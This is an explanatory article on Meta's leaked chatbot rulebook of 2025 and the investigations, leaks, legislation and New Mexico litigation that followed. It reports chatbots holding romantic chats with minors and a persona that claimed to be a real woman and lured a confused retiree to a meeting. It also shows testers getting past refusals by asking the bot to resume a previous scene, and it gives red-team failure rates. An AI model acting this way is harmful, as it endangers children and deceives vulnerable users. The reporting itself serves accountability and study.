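# Meta's leaked chatbot rules of 2025, and leaks as a source of AI transparency

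## What the leaked document said and how it was used

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, runs a general chatbot, Meta AI, and thousands of AI characters, which are chatbots with personas created by Meta or its users. Its internal rulebook for what these systems may produce, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (the Standards), ran to more than 200 pages. The journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed it on 14 August 2025 in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). The best-known passage allowed chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual".

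Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. In response to questions Horwitz had sent earlier that month, the company removed the passages permitting flirtation and romantic roleplay with children before the public learned of them. How the document reached Reuters is not public. When Hendrix (2025) asked where it came from in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz answered by explaining what it was for.

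### From a written rule to a chatbot's answers

Content standards are a company's internal rules on which chatbot outputs are acceptable, written for the people who build, train and check the system. Reviewers judge large numbers of answers after the model has produced them, and they need to judge them consistently. A rule against "sexual content" alone would leave each reviewer to decide what counts, so a rulebook adds worked examples.

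In the Standards, a case can consist of a sample prompt (the user's message), a sample answer marked acceptable or unacceptable, and a reason for that label. One entry covers a request for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift topless, covering her breasts with her hands. The picture marked unacceptable shows roughly what the user requested, while the acceptable one shows Swift clutching a very large fish to her chest. A reviewer handling a similar request can compare the model's output with the two pictures.

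Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta's staff and contract trainers consulted the document prompt by prompt. He called it an "operational document" that Meta was using to train the model, not loose thoughts about what the guidelines might be. Other reporting fits his account. Smith (2025), writing in *Fortune* a week before the leak, described contract workers whom Meta hires through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier to review people's chats with its bots and improve its AI. Fox News later covered a separate set of leaked Meta guidelines, on child sexual exploitation, which contractors also use in training.

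It is less clear how the reviewers' verdicts then changed Meta's models, so this account relies on general industry practice. Developers commonly have raters score or rank a model's answers. They may then train the model further on the answers that scored well, or train a second model to predict the raters' scores and adjust the chatbot until its answers get higher predicted scores. Before release, testers who try to provoke forbidden outputs (red-teaming) can use the same written standards to tell what is forbidden. After release, developers can apply the standards through automatic filters that screen what the chatbot produces. Horwitz's reporting does not establish which of these methods Meta combined with the Standards.

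The Standards stated that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz took this to mean that an acceptable answer might be a little unfortunate, but staff would not adjust the model because of it. An entry marking a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable therefore means that reviewers had no grounds for correcting such a reply, but it does not prove that Meta trained its chatbots to flirt with children.

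According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

### What the rules allowed and forbade

Meta's staff had tried to separate romance from sex in the rules on children. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* printed two sample answers to a flirtatious message from a high-school student. The rules allowed the one that described an embrace and kisses but not the one that said sex would follow. Another entry let chatbots describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness", and gave a sample answer addressed to a shirtless eight-year-old. The entry barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. That age is odd because Meta offers its chatbots to users aged 13 and over, so the rule as quoted covered only children too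 young to be allowed to use them. The document's 200 pages may have included a matching rule for teenagers, but Reuters quoted none.

The section on race banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". A chatbot could therefore write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people" if a user asked for one. The sample answer that Engadget reproduced cites average IQ scores and presents the conclusion as fact. The rules still prohibited dehumanising language, such as a comparison with monkeys.

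The Standards allowed Meta AI to make false statements if it acknowledged that they were untrue. For example, it could write an article making the "verifiably false" claim, as the Standards described it, that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added a disclaimer.

The quoted rules restricted how chatbots could phrase medical advice but did not require it to be true. Meta AI could not give definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice in phrases like "I recommend", but a chatbot could tell someone that doctors typically treat stage 4 colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The reason given was that there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

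For images, the entries worked by degree. The table sets out the examples that Reuters described.

| The user's request | Acceptable response | Beyond the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor Swift "completely naked", or with "enormous breasts" | Refusal | Any such picture, even with a disclaimer |
| Taylor Swift topless, covering herself with her hands | Swift holding an enormous fish | The topless picture |
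| "kids fighting" | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |
| "man disemboweling a woman" | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacking her with it |
| "Hurting an old man" | An old man being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company should never have allowed such conversations with children. He called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them. The policies, he said, "prohibit content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors", but he acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it would not share the updated document. It had no comment on the examples involving race, a royal, Swift and violence.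 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, soon demanded documents from the company in an investigation noted by Georgetown Law.

In a fuller statement to Engadget, Meta said that "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" existed separately from its policies and showed teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios".

There is some truth to this. A long rulebook with hundreds of samples will contain mistakes, and approval by several departments does not mean that a senior person considered each sample. But there is little difference between policy and example in such a document, because a reviewer who compares outputs with the samples is in practice applying them. The permission also appeared more than once, as a general statement and again in sample answers, at least one of which included a written reason. Internal emails that later surfaced in court are relevant to whether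 "erroneous" was the right word.

Outsiders could not check Stone's account of the underlying policies either. Meta publishes its rules on child sexual exploitation in users' posts, with a log of changes, but all its guide for parents said about the chatbots' rules was that "guidelines" tell a model "what it can and cannot produce".

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford Law School scholar who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would let its bots generate some of this material, particularly the passage on race and intelligence. She said that producing troubling content is clearly different, morally, ethically and technically, from letting a user post it, though the law had no answers yet.

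Horwitz made the same point to Hendrix by comparing Meta's rules for its chatbots with its rules for users. He was fairly sure that a user could post a sexualised fan picture of Swift that Meta AI had to refuse to make, which would make the chatbot rules stricter in that case. He was also confident that Meta would not let a user address a child in the terms that the Standards accepted from a chatbot. If he is right on both counts, Meta had recognised that its own speech needed separate rules, but had made some of them looser than its rules for users.

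### What earlier tests had shown

The behaviour was already public before August. According to Zafar's *Meta Thought It Was Okay For Its AI Chatbot To Tell Kids*, the magazine *Fast Company* reported in February 2025 that AI characters on Instagram could resemble children and hold romantic conversations. One of them, "Ageless Love", presented itself to a user as a 15-year-old.

In April, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described a much larger test. Reporters posed as users of different ages in hundreds of conversations over several months. When they began in January, Meta AI would enter sexual scenarios with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even if the user started by stating their age and school grade. The bot often refused to continue or tried to change the subject, but reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return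 to the previous scene.

Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but it still changed its products. Accounts registered to minors could no longer use Meta AI for sexual roleplay, and 404 Media found that Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio, Meta's tool for building AI characters. In the last days before publication, the *Journal*'s testers found that Meta AI still often went along with romantic scenarios when a user claimed to be underage.

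A test of this sort shows what a chatbot can produce, but not whether the company regards the result as a failure, so the company can reply that testers forced the system into something it was never meant to do. In an internal note quoted by The Wall Street Journal, one employee did describe the problem as a failure, writing that in red-teaming the AI would "violate its rules" within a few prompts, even after the tester gave an age of 13. Only someone who has the rules can tell which outputs broke them. The Standards answered that question for some cases. Explicit sex with a child was a violation, but a romantic scene that stopped just short of it was not. Reuters gave no date for the version Horwitz saw, so matching particular test results from early 2025 to particular entries is risky.

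The rulebook also made insiders' earlier accounts of Meta's motives more credible. People familiar with the episode told the *Journal* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset in 2023 that his staff were being too cautious, and that the company then loosened its rules, including by exempting romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards. A written permission that the company has confirmed as authentic is much harder to dispute than memories of meetings, although it doesn't establish who wanted the permission or why.

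### The retiree, and the rules that were missing

On the same day as the main report, Horwitz (2025) published *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and had recently become confused. He exchanged Facebook messages with "Big sis Billie", an AI character made by Meta. The chatbot turned the conversation romantic, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him a New York address. In March 2025 he hurried out in the dark to catch a train there, fell, and died of his injuries three days later. A notice that messages came from AI and might be inaccurate appeared at the top of the chat, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

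Horwitz found nothing in the Standards that restricted bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet in person. Meta had also left in place the provisions that allowed false information and romantic roleplay with adults. This doesn't prove that different rules would have saved Wongbandue, since a chatbot can break its rules. But a reviewer reading his chat would have found no rule in the Standards that it broke. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter tested Big sis Billie and other Meta personas, and they still suggested meetings and insisted that they were real.

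### How much of the document is public

Readers have to take the claim about missing rules on trust, because Reuters published only excerpts of the Standards. The text of the two reports quotes or describes about twenty rules and samples from a document of more than 200 pages. Readers can judge the quoted entries on their wording, but they would need the whole document to confirm that a rule appears nowhere in it or to see how typical the quoted entries are. Only Reuters, its source and Meta are known to have had all the pages.

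Horwitz and his Reuters colleague Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting. The prize citation described their work as showing Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation". Both chatbot reports are among the six winning pieces. The other four concern fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms and also draw on internal company documents.

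## What Congress, regulators and Meta did after the report

### Hawley's demand for documents

Senator Hawley called for a congressional investigation on the day the story appeared, in a post on X recorded in MLex's *US Senator Hawley calls for congressional investigation into Meta chatbots* (2025). He opened one himself the next day, as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 15 August, Hawley (2025) said the subcommittee would look into whether Meta's AI products enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harms to children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He wanted to learn who had approved the rules, how long they had been in effect and what Meta had done to stop the conduct. He gave the company until 19 September to produce five groups of records:

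- every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the Standards, including regional variants and the policies that came before and after them
- a list of the products the Standards governed, with enforcement manuals, specifications for automatic filters, guidelines for evaluators and controls based on age
- safety reviews, red-teaming reports and incident logs that mentioned minors, romantic roleplay, in-person meetings, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation, plus anything staff had prepared on these risks for senior leaders
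- drafts and final versions of Meta's statements to users, advertisers, app stores, regulators and Congress about the safety of minors and the limits on medical advice
- records showing who decided to remove or revise parts of the Standards, when and why, and what then changed in the products

Hawley also told Meta to preserve all relevant material, including messages on personal devices that staff used for work.

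The first item on Hawley's list depended on the leak, because it asked for a document by title. A general request for safety policies would have left Meta some room to choose which documents fit the description. Meta had also already confirmed that the document was real. The drafts he requested could also help test Meta's explanation that the passages on children were errors, because a sentence that stayed in through several rounds of review would be harder to explain as a mistake than one that someone added late and nobody checked.

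In 2023, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Meta whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. By his account, the company ignored the question. After the leak, he could ask about a specific document. Markey (2025) wrote to Meta again on 8 September 2025, requesting a copy of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and asking how staff added examples to it and whether red-teamers had access to it.

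### The investigation so far

Meta missed Hawley's first deadline. It then began handing over documents and blamed a technical issue for the delay, according to Fox News. The documents are not public. In a November update to *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, Werner (2025) wrote that senators had criticised the documents as incomplete and that Hawley had raised the possibility of subpoenas. The update gives no source for either claim, so it deserves little weight.

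The subcommittee held a hearing in the week of the deadline. Zuckerberg turned down an invitation to testify, and the witnesses were three parents, psychologists and experts on AI safety. *ICYMI* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025) quotes most fully from a mother who testified as "Jane Doe". Her son had become paranoid and cut his arm with a knife after using Character.AI, another company's companion chatbot, whose app was rated for ages 12 and over. By then the senators were looking beyond Meta's rulebook to harm to children across the industry.

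On 18 September Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The companies had until 17 October to respond. An annex to the letter to Meta listed 14 requests (Hawley, 2025). Hawley asked for all safety testing on children and teenagers, and whether anyone had suppressed or delayed such research. He also asked which design features were meant to increase the time people spent with the chatbots, and how the company had weighed those features against the risks. Other requests concerned the number of users under 18, the hours they spent on the platform by day and by night, and how often new users entered a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it within the hour.

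These are good questions, but none refers to a specific internal document, and the last is a request for "all documents related to each of the questions". Hawley also offered to discuss a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material, so a company could comply in full without making any documents public.

As of early December 2026, the subcommittee does not appear to have published the Standards, any other record from Meta or any findings, so the public has no answer from its investigation to Hawley's questions about who approved the rules and how long they applied. The subcommittee has continued to work on the broader subject of children's safety online, and held a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox on 17 November 2026 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

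Hawley will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Richard Durbin, retires the same month, so a new chair will decide whether to pursue Meta's documents, publish those the subcommittee already has or drop the matter. There is some reason to expect continued interest, since several Democrats signed a letter to Meta about the Standards and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI hearings and subpoenas from the new Congress (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).

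### Letters from other officials

Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat, led a bipartisan group of ten senators, including Hawley, who wrote to Zuckerberg on 19 August with 11 questions and a deadline of 1 September (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). The senators asked Meta to commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children. They also asked who had signed off on the original policies, what had changed in 2025 and how safety work related to the time it took to bring a product to market. They requested the updated policies, saying it was unclear what the revisions were and whether they covered violent and false content.

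Markey went further in September, when his main demand was that Meta stop all minors from using its chatbots until it could show that they would not put children's privacy and safety at risk. He gave Meta until 29 September to answer his questions. No reply from Meta to either letter appears to be public.

Both letters cite Reuters' reporting on the leaked rules in their footnotes, although Markey had already asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots. In a joint letter to AI companies on 25 August, the attorneys general of 44 states also referred to internal Meta documents approving AI assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", and urged stronger child-safety standards for AI systems.

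### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without a specific law enforcement purpose. It wanted to know how the companies evaluated the safety of their chatbots, limited harm to children and informed parents of the risks. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said the study would also cover how long each age group spent with the chatbots, which characters each preferred, and how common sexually themed interactions were.

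The commissioners' statements suggest that this inquiry had several causes, although it began four weeks after the leak and Meta was one of its targets. Holyoak had already called for a market study of companion bots, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opens with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Reuters report may have helped to bring the inquiry forward, but there was separate pressure for one.

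The FTC's report was still "forthcoming" in June 2026, when Miller and Swift interviewed the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, for *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (2026). He said the report could give lawmakers empirical evidence in a debate that relied on anecdotes and prominent incidents, and that it would inform the agency's own enforcement. He told MLex (2026) that the FTC had chosen few companies because "we didn't want this thing to last forever". The agency does not appear to have released the report by early December. The report is unlikely to include Meta's rules, since reports of this kind normally summarise companies' submissions rather than reprint them.

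### The GUARD Act

Hawley's main legislative response is the GUARD Act, which he introduced in October 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 3062* puts the maximum fine at $100,000 per offence. Providers would have to check every user's age by a better method than asking for a birth date, and freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check.

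The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* noted that civil liberties and privacy groups objected to language they considered too broad. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May, according to U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), and it has been waiting on the calendar for a vote. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

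It also competes with four other proposals on children's online safety, some of which deal with chatbots. A Senate committee advanced them in August 2026. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, they were likely to clash with a package that the House had already passed and several senators had called "toothless".

The leak may have contributed to the GUARD Act, since it prompted the investigation that led to the September hearing. But the sponsors introduced the bill alongside parents whose children had died or harmed themselves, and Hawley's argument for it was mainly about those cases. The bill's main provisions would regulate what chatbots do and who may use them. They would not require companies to publish their content standards, so they do little about the secrecy that made the leak newsworthy.

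### Changes to Meta's chatbots

There is good evidence that Reuters' questions prompted Meta's first change, the removal of the passages on romance with children. Markey wrote that Meta did not revise the rules until the report made them public, which is slightly inaccurate because Meta made this change before the report was published.

Later in August, Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway told TechCrunch that the company was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. Meta had previously allowed these subjects when it considered the conversation "appropriate", as TechBriefly (2025) noted. The company also said it would keep minors away from user-made characters designed for sexual roleplay. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta described these steps as "temporary",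 with further controls to follow.

The leak probably caused the part about romance. It explains the rest less well, because the published excerpts of the Standards contained no rule on suicide or eating disorders. Raine's parents sued OpenAI the same month, and OpenAI promised new protections for teenagers at about the same time as Meta did.

In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics their children discussed. In January 2026, shortly before New Mexico's lawsuit against the company went to trial, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. The pause applied to accounts with a teenager's birth date and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers.

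Under the pause, teenagers can still use Meta AI, the general assistant, with age-appropriate protections. Markey had asked for more, as he wanted minors off all of Meta's chatbots. The exception is also odd because Meta AI was one of the bots that had entered sexual scenarios with *The Wall Street Journal*'s testers. By January the company was dealing with the Senate, the FTC and a trial at once, and no public evidence shows how much the leaked rules still influenced its decision.

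### The second leak

Meta had declined in August to release the revised Standards. The public learned the details of the correction from another leak in September, when *Business Insider* obtained the guidelines on child sexual exploitation that contractors were using to train Meta's chatbots. *Business Insider* published an excerpt, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. The table compares the rules from the two leaks.

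| Subject | The Standards | Contractor guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic roleplay with a child | Acceptable if it stopped short of describing sexual actions | Unacceptable if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one |
| Descriptions of a child | Acceptable to describe attractiveness, but not to present a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Unacceptable to describe or discuss a minor in a sexualised manner |
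| Advice to a minor about romantic or intimate contact | Not in the published excerpts | Unacceptable, even about holding hands or hugging |
| Romantic stories for a minor | Not in the published excerpts | Acceptable if non-sexual and non-sensual, and if neither the user nor the chatbot is a character |
| Child sexual abuse as a topic | Not in the published excerpts | Acceptable to give information, but not to enable, encourage or endorse abuse |
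| Race, false claims, medical information, violence | Several permissive entries | Not in the published excerpts |

The first two rows nearly reverse the passages Reuters had quoted. This, together with the timing, is the best evidence that the leak changed the instructions given to the people who trained the chatbots, not only the wording of one document. The new ban on romantic roleplay also covers an adult who asks the chatbot to pretend to be a child.

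The new guidelines' exception for stories lets a teenager ask for something in the style of *Romeo and Juliet*, provided that neither the teenager nor the chatbot is one of the lovers. In one sample answer that the Standards had accepted, quoted in eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*, the chatbot spoke as "I" and led the user to a bed. A reviewer applying the new guidelines would have to reject that answer both because it is sensual and because its characters are the chatbot and the child.

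The guidelines draw a similar distinction on the subject of abuse, defining "discuss" as "providing information without visualization". A chatbot may explain in general terms how adults groom children, which a worried teenager might well need to know, but it may not act out or depict an example. Reviewers still have to judge where explanation becomes depiction, so a ban on the topic would have been easier to apply, though probably worse for children.

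Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told *Business Insider* that the guidelines reflected the company's policy of prohibiting sexualised or romantic roleplay involving minors, and that Meta had additional safeguards. He had not mentioned romance when he described the policy to Reuters in August. Fox News paraphrased the later comment, so the difference may partly be one of wording. If the difference is real, Meta had broadened the policy that it said had been in place all along.

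All three letters from senators had asked for the corrected rules in some form. Hawley requested the policies that succeeded the Standards, the Schatz group the updated set, and Markey new examples of acceptable answers to minors. But a news outlet made some of the new rules public from leaked papers, within about seven weeks of the first report. Those papers concern child sexual exploitation and do not show whether Meta has changed the entries on race, false claims, medical information and violence.

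## What court records added to the leaked document

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on 5 December 2023, according to the state's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued after the trial. Reuters reported on the Standards twenty months after he sued. Torrez argued that Meta had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to children, and that the harm amounted to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. The lawsuit later revealed in much more detail what Meta's staff had written to each other about chatbots and children.

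### How chatbots entered the case

Torrez originally sued over feeds that he considered addictive and design choices that left children exposed to predators. By the autumn of 2025 his office was also seeking Meta's records on chatbots through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can make each side hand over documents and testimony. Meta could refuse a reporter's request for its rules without legal penalty, but a judge can penalize a party that defies a discovery order.

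In a 10 October filing quoted in Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits*, Meta objected that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the case. It also called the request "entirely infeasible" because only two months remained to gather evidence and four before the trial. Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November, although it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce.

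Meta also filed a motion to keep chatbots out of the trial itself. The subject still came up, whatever limits the judge set. The state presented results of chatbot tests in February 2026, an expert witness discussed the chatbots in May, and the final judgment contains an order about them.

The leak may have led to all this, since Meta was fighting the state's request eight weeks after the Reuters report. But it is not established that the state's motions cited the report, and by October the state had other reasons to ask, including *The Wall Street Journal*'s tests and the FTC's inquiry. It is also unclear whether the Standards became an exhibit. The judgment never names them, but judges do not cite every exhibit they receive.

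### The internal messages

On 26 January 2026, a week before the trial began, a filing in the case made a set of internal Meta documents public. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. If these documents came from the disputed chatbot records, Meta produced them within eleven weeks of the hearing.

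Some of the objections came from senior staff. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, who led Meta's policy on child safety, opposed a product that would let adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, questioned whether the company wanted its products to be known for sexualised companionship, and he expected a public backlash.

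According to records from February 2024, including a meeting summary, Zuckerberg wanted to stop chatbots from having explicit conversations with younger users, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But he also wanted the rules to be less restrictive than his staff had proposed, and to let adults have racier conversations.

In another exchange between two employees, about parental controls, one wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes the message without naming either employee.

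The state argued that these records show Zuckerberg rejecting guardrails that his safety staff had recommended. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". It said that even the selected documents showed that Zuckerberg had barred explicit chats for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Zuckerberg's recorded view on underage characters for adults matched Sinha's and Davis's, so it would be wrong to say he overruled them on that. On parental controls, the evidence favours the state. Meta announced such controls only in October 2025. The meeting summary supports the *Journal*'s earlier report that Zuckerberg thought his staff were being too cautious about what the chatbots should be allowed to do in general.

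Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages cited in the filing, so none of them gives his reasons in his own words. This matters most for the exchange about parental controls, in which an employee tells a colleague what the leaders of the AI group said about a decision by Zuckerberg. The employee was writing at the time and had no obvious reason to invent the decision. The leaders may have described his view accurately, or they may have used his name to end an argument.

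The state also chose which messages to cite, as is normal in a lawsuit. Meta's complaint about selection would be more convincing if the company had released other messages that supported a different conclusion. It may have legitimate reasons not to release more, such as its employees' privacy.

### Was the permission an error?

When Meta confirmed the Standards in August 2025, its spokesman called the passages on children "erroneous". He could have meant that someone wrote them by mistake and nobody noticed, that they were a deliberate choice Meta now considered wrong, or that they contradicted a separate policy. The messages are evidence against an unnoticed mistake, at least for the general permission to engage children in romantic conversations.

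The court records show that Meta's most senior safety staff were discussing romance, sex and minors in early 2024, and that the chief executive had a recorded opinion on the subject. The limit he reportedly set for young users was on "explicit" conversations. The Standards drew nearly the same line for children, allowing romance but forbidding descriptions of sex. The published entries are roughly what one would expect from a rule-writer who knew only that explicit content was off limits.

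No public document connects the messages to the Standards, and none of the reported messages mentions the Standards or any of the sample answers. The messages date from early 2024, but Reuters gave no date for its version of the Standards. Sinha and Davis's objections were about adults who wanted underage characters, while the most criticised passage was about children who talked to a chatbot.

Some of the court records support Meta's account. Its spokesman said in August that company policy prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, and the February 2024 records describe a similar decision. So at least part of the policy he described seems to have existed well before the leak.

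The sample answer addressed to a shirtless eight-year-old may also have been a mistake. Nothing in the messages suggests that anyone senior wanted it or knew of it, and Meta did not offer its chatbots to children that young. The general permission for romance is much harder to explain as a mistake. Only the drafting history, which Senator Hawley has requested, could show who wrote and approved each entry.

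### A failure rate for an unreleased product

At the trial in February, the state presented a Meta red-teaming report on a chatbot product. The report was dated 6 June 2025, ten weeks before the leak. The product's failure rate was 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a category covering sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm.

In tests, an unreleased Meta chatbot product failed to protect children about two times in three. Meta said these results were why it never launched the product. Axios, which reported the figures, changed its headline to *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

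The percentages can also mislead even if they are accurate, because red-teamers look for requests that break the system and don't send a representative sample of messages. If 668 of 1,000 attempts produce a forbidden answer, the failure rate is 66.8%, but this doesn't measure how often a teenager in an ordinary conversation would get such an answer. A more skilful team would find a higher rate in the same chatbot.

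The rate also depends on the testers' grading rules. If they followed rules like those in the Standards, a flirtatious reply to a child would have counted as a pass, and an outsider with stricter rules would have recorded more failures.

Meta's explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the tests worked as intended. But it does not show that the chatbots Meta had already released were safe, and the *Journal*'s reporters had drawn sexual roleplay from those a few months earlier. The released chatbots' failure rates in the same tests would be the most useful comparison, but they do not appear to be public.

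### The verdict and the order on chatbots

A jury heard the consumer protection claims between 2 February and 24 March 2026. The judge told jurors to work out how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. The jurors found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. That total is based on a count of young users and is not specific to chatbots.

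Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury in May. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, into a fund that the state can spend over five years. This brought the total to $942 million. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Associated Press, 2026) reports on a separate case, in which a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation.

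Four of the judgment's 201 paragraphs deal with chatbots. In paragraph 33, Biedscheid found that the harm on Meta's platforms extended to sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots in this way. The word "misuse" fits poorly, because the Standards had marked some romantic exchanges with children as acceptable. But the judge's reasoning did not depend on what Meta's rules allowed.

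In paragraphs 157 and 158, Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the proceedings describing how teenagers get around its safety tools. Yet when it came to chatbots, he wrote, the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as instructed. He concluded that harmful use was foreseeable. That conclusion weakens the defence Meta gave the *Journal* in 2025, when it dismissed the testers' conversations as manufactured.

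Paragraph 159 orders Meta to "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a person under 18.

Because the order covers romance as well as sex, Meta could not comply with it while following the Standards as Reuters quoted them. The guidelines that leaked in September 2025 come much closer to complying. The order is still stricter than a rulebook, since a written rule can prohibit an output but cannot by itself prevent it. The order is also vague in places. Biedscheid did not define "romantic", and "discusses", read literally, could cover an adult who wants to talk about abuse they suffered as a child. The September guidelines dealt with that kind of problem by allowing information about abuse and forbidding depictions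 of it.

The judge said in paragraph 148 that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp, where Meta AI is also available. Paragraph 159 refers to Meta's chatbots without naming a platform, so the parties may disagree about which chatbots it covers.

Meta might challenge the chatbot order on free speech grounds, since a ban on romantic conversation restricts content directly. Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, partly because of the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post. He gave no similar analysis for chatbots. Section 230 may help Meta less with chatbots, because Meta's own system writes the replies.

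As of early December 2026, the status of any appeal is unclear, and no appellate ruling appears to have changed the judgment. Meta's obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond. Biedscheid declined to appoint a monitor. Instead, Meta must file a report in the case every June and December on its compliance with each measure. The first report is due on 31 December 2026, unless an appeal has paused the period.

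### The settlement with 47 states

Twenty days after the New Mexico judgment, Meta settled a separate lawsuit with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories for up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the company did not admit wrongdoing. The federal court entered the settlement as a judgment the same day, 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

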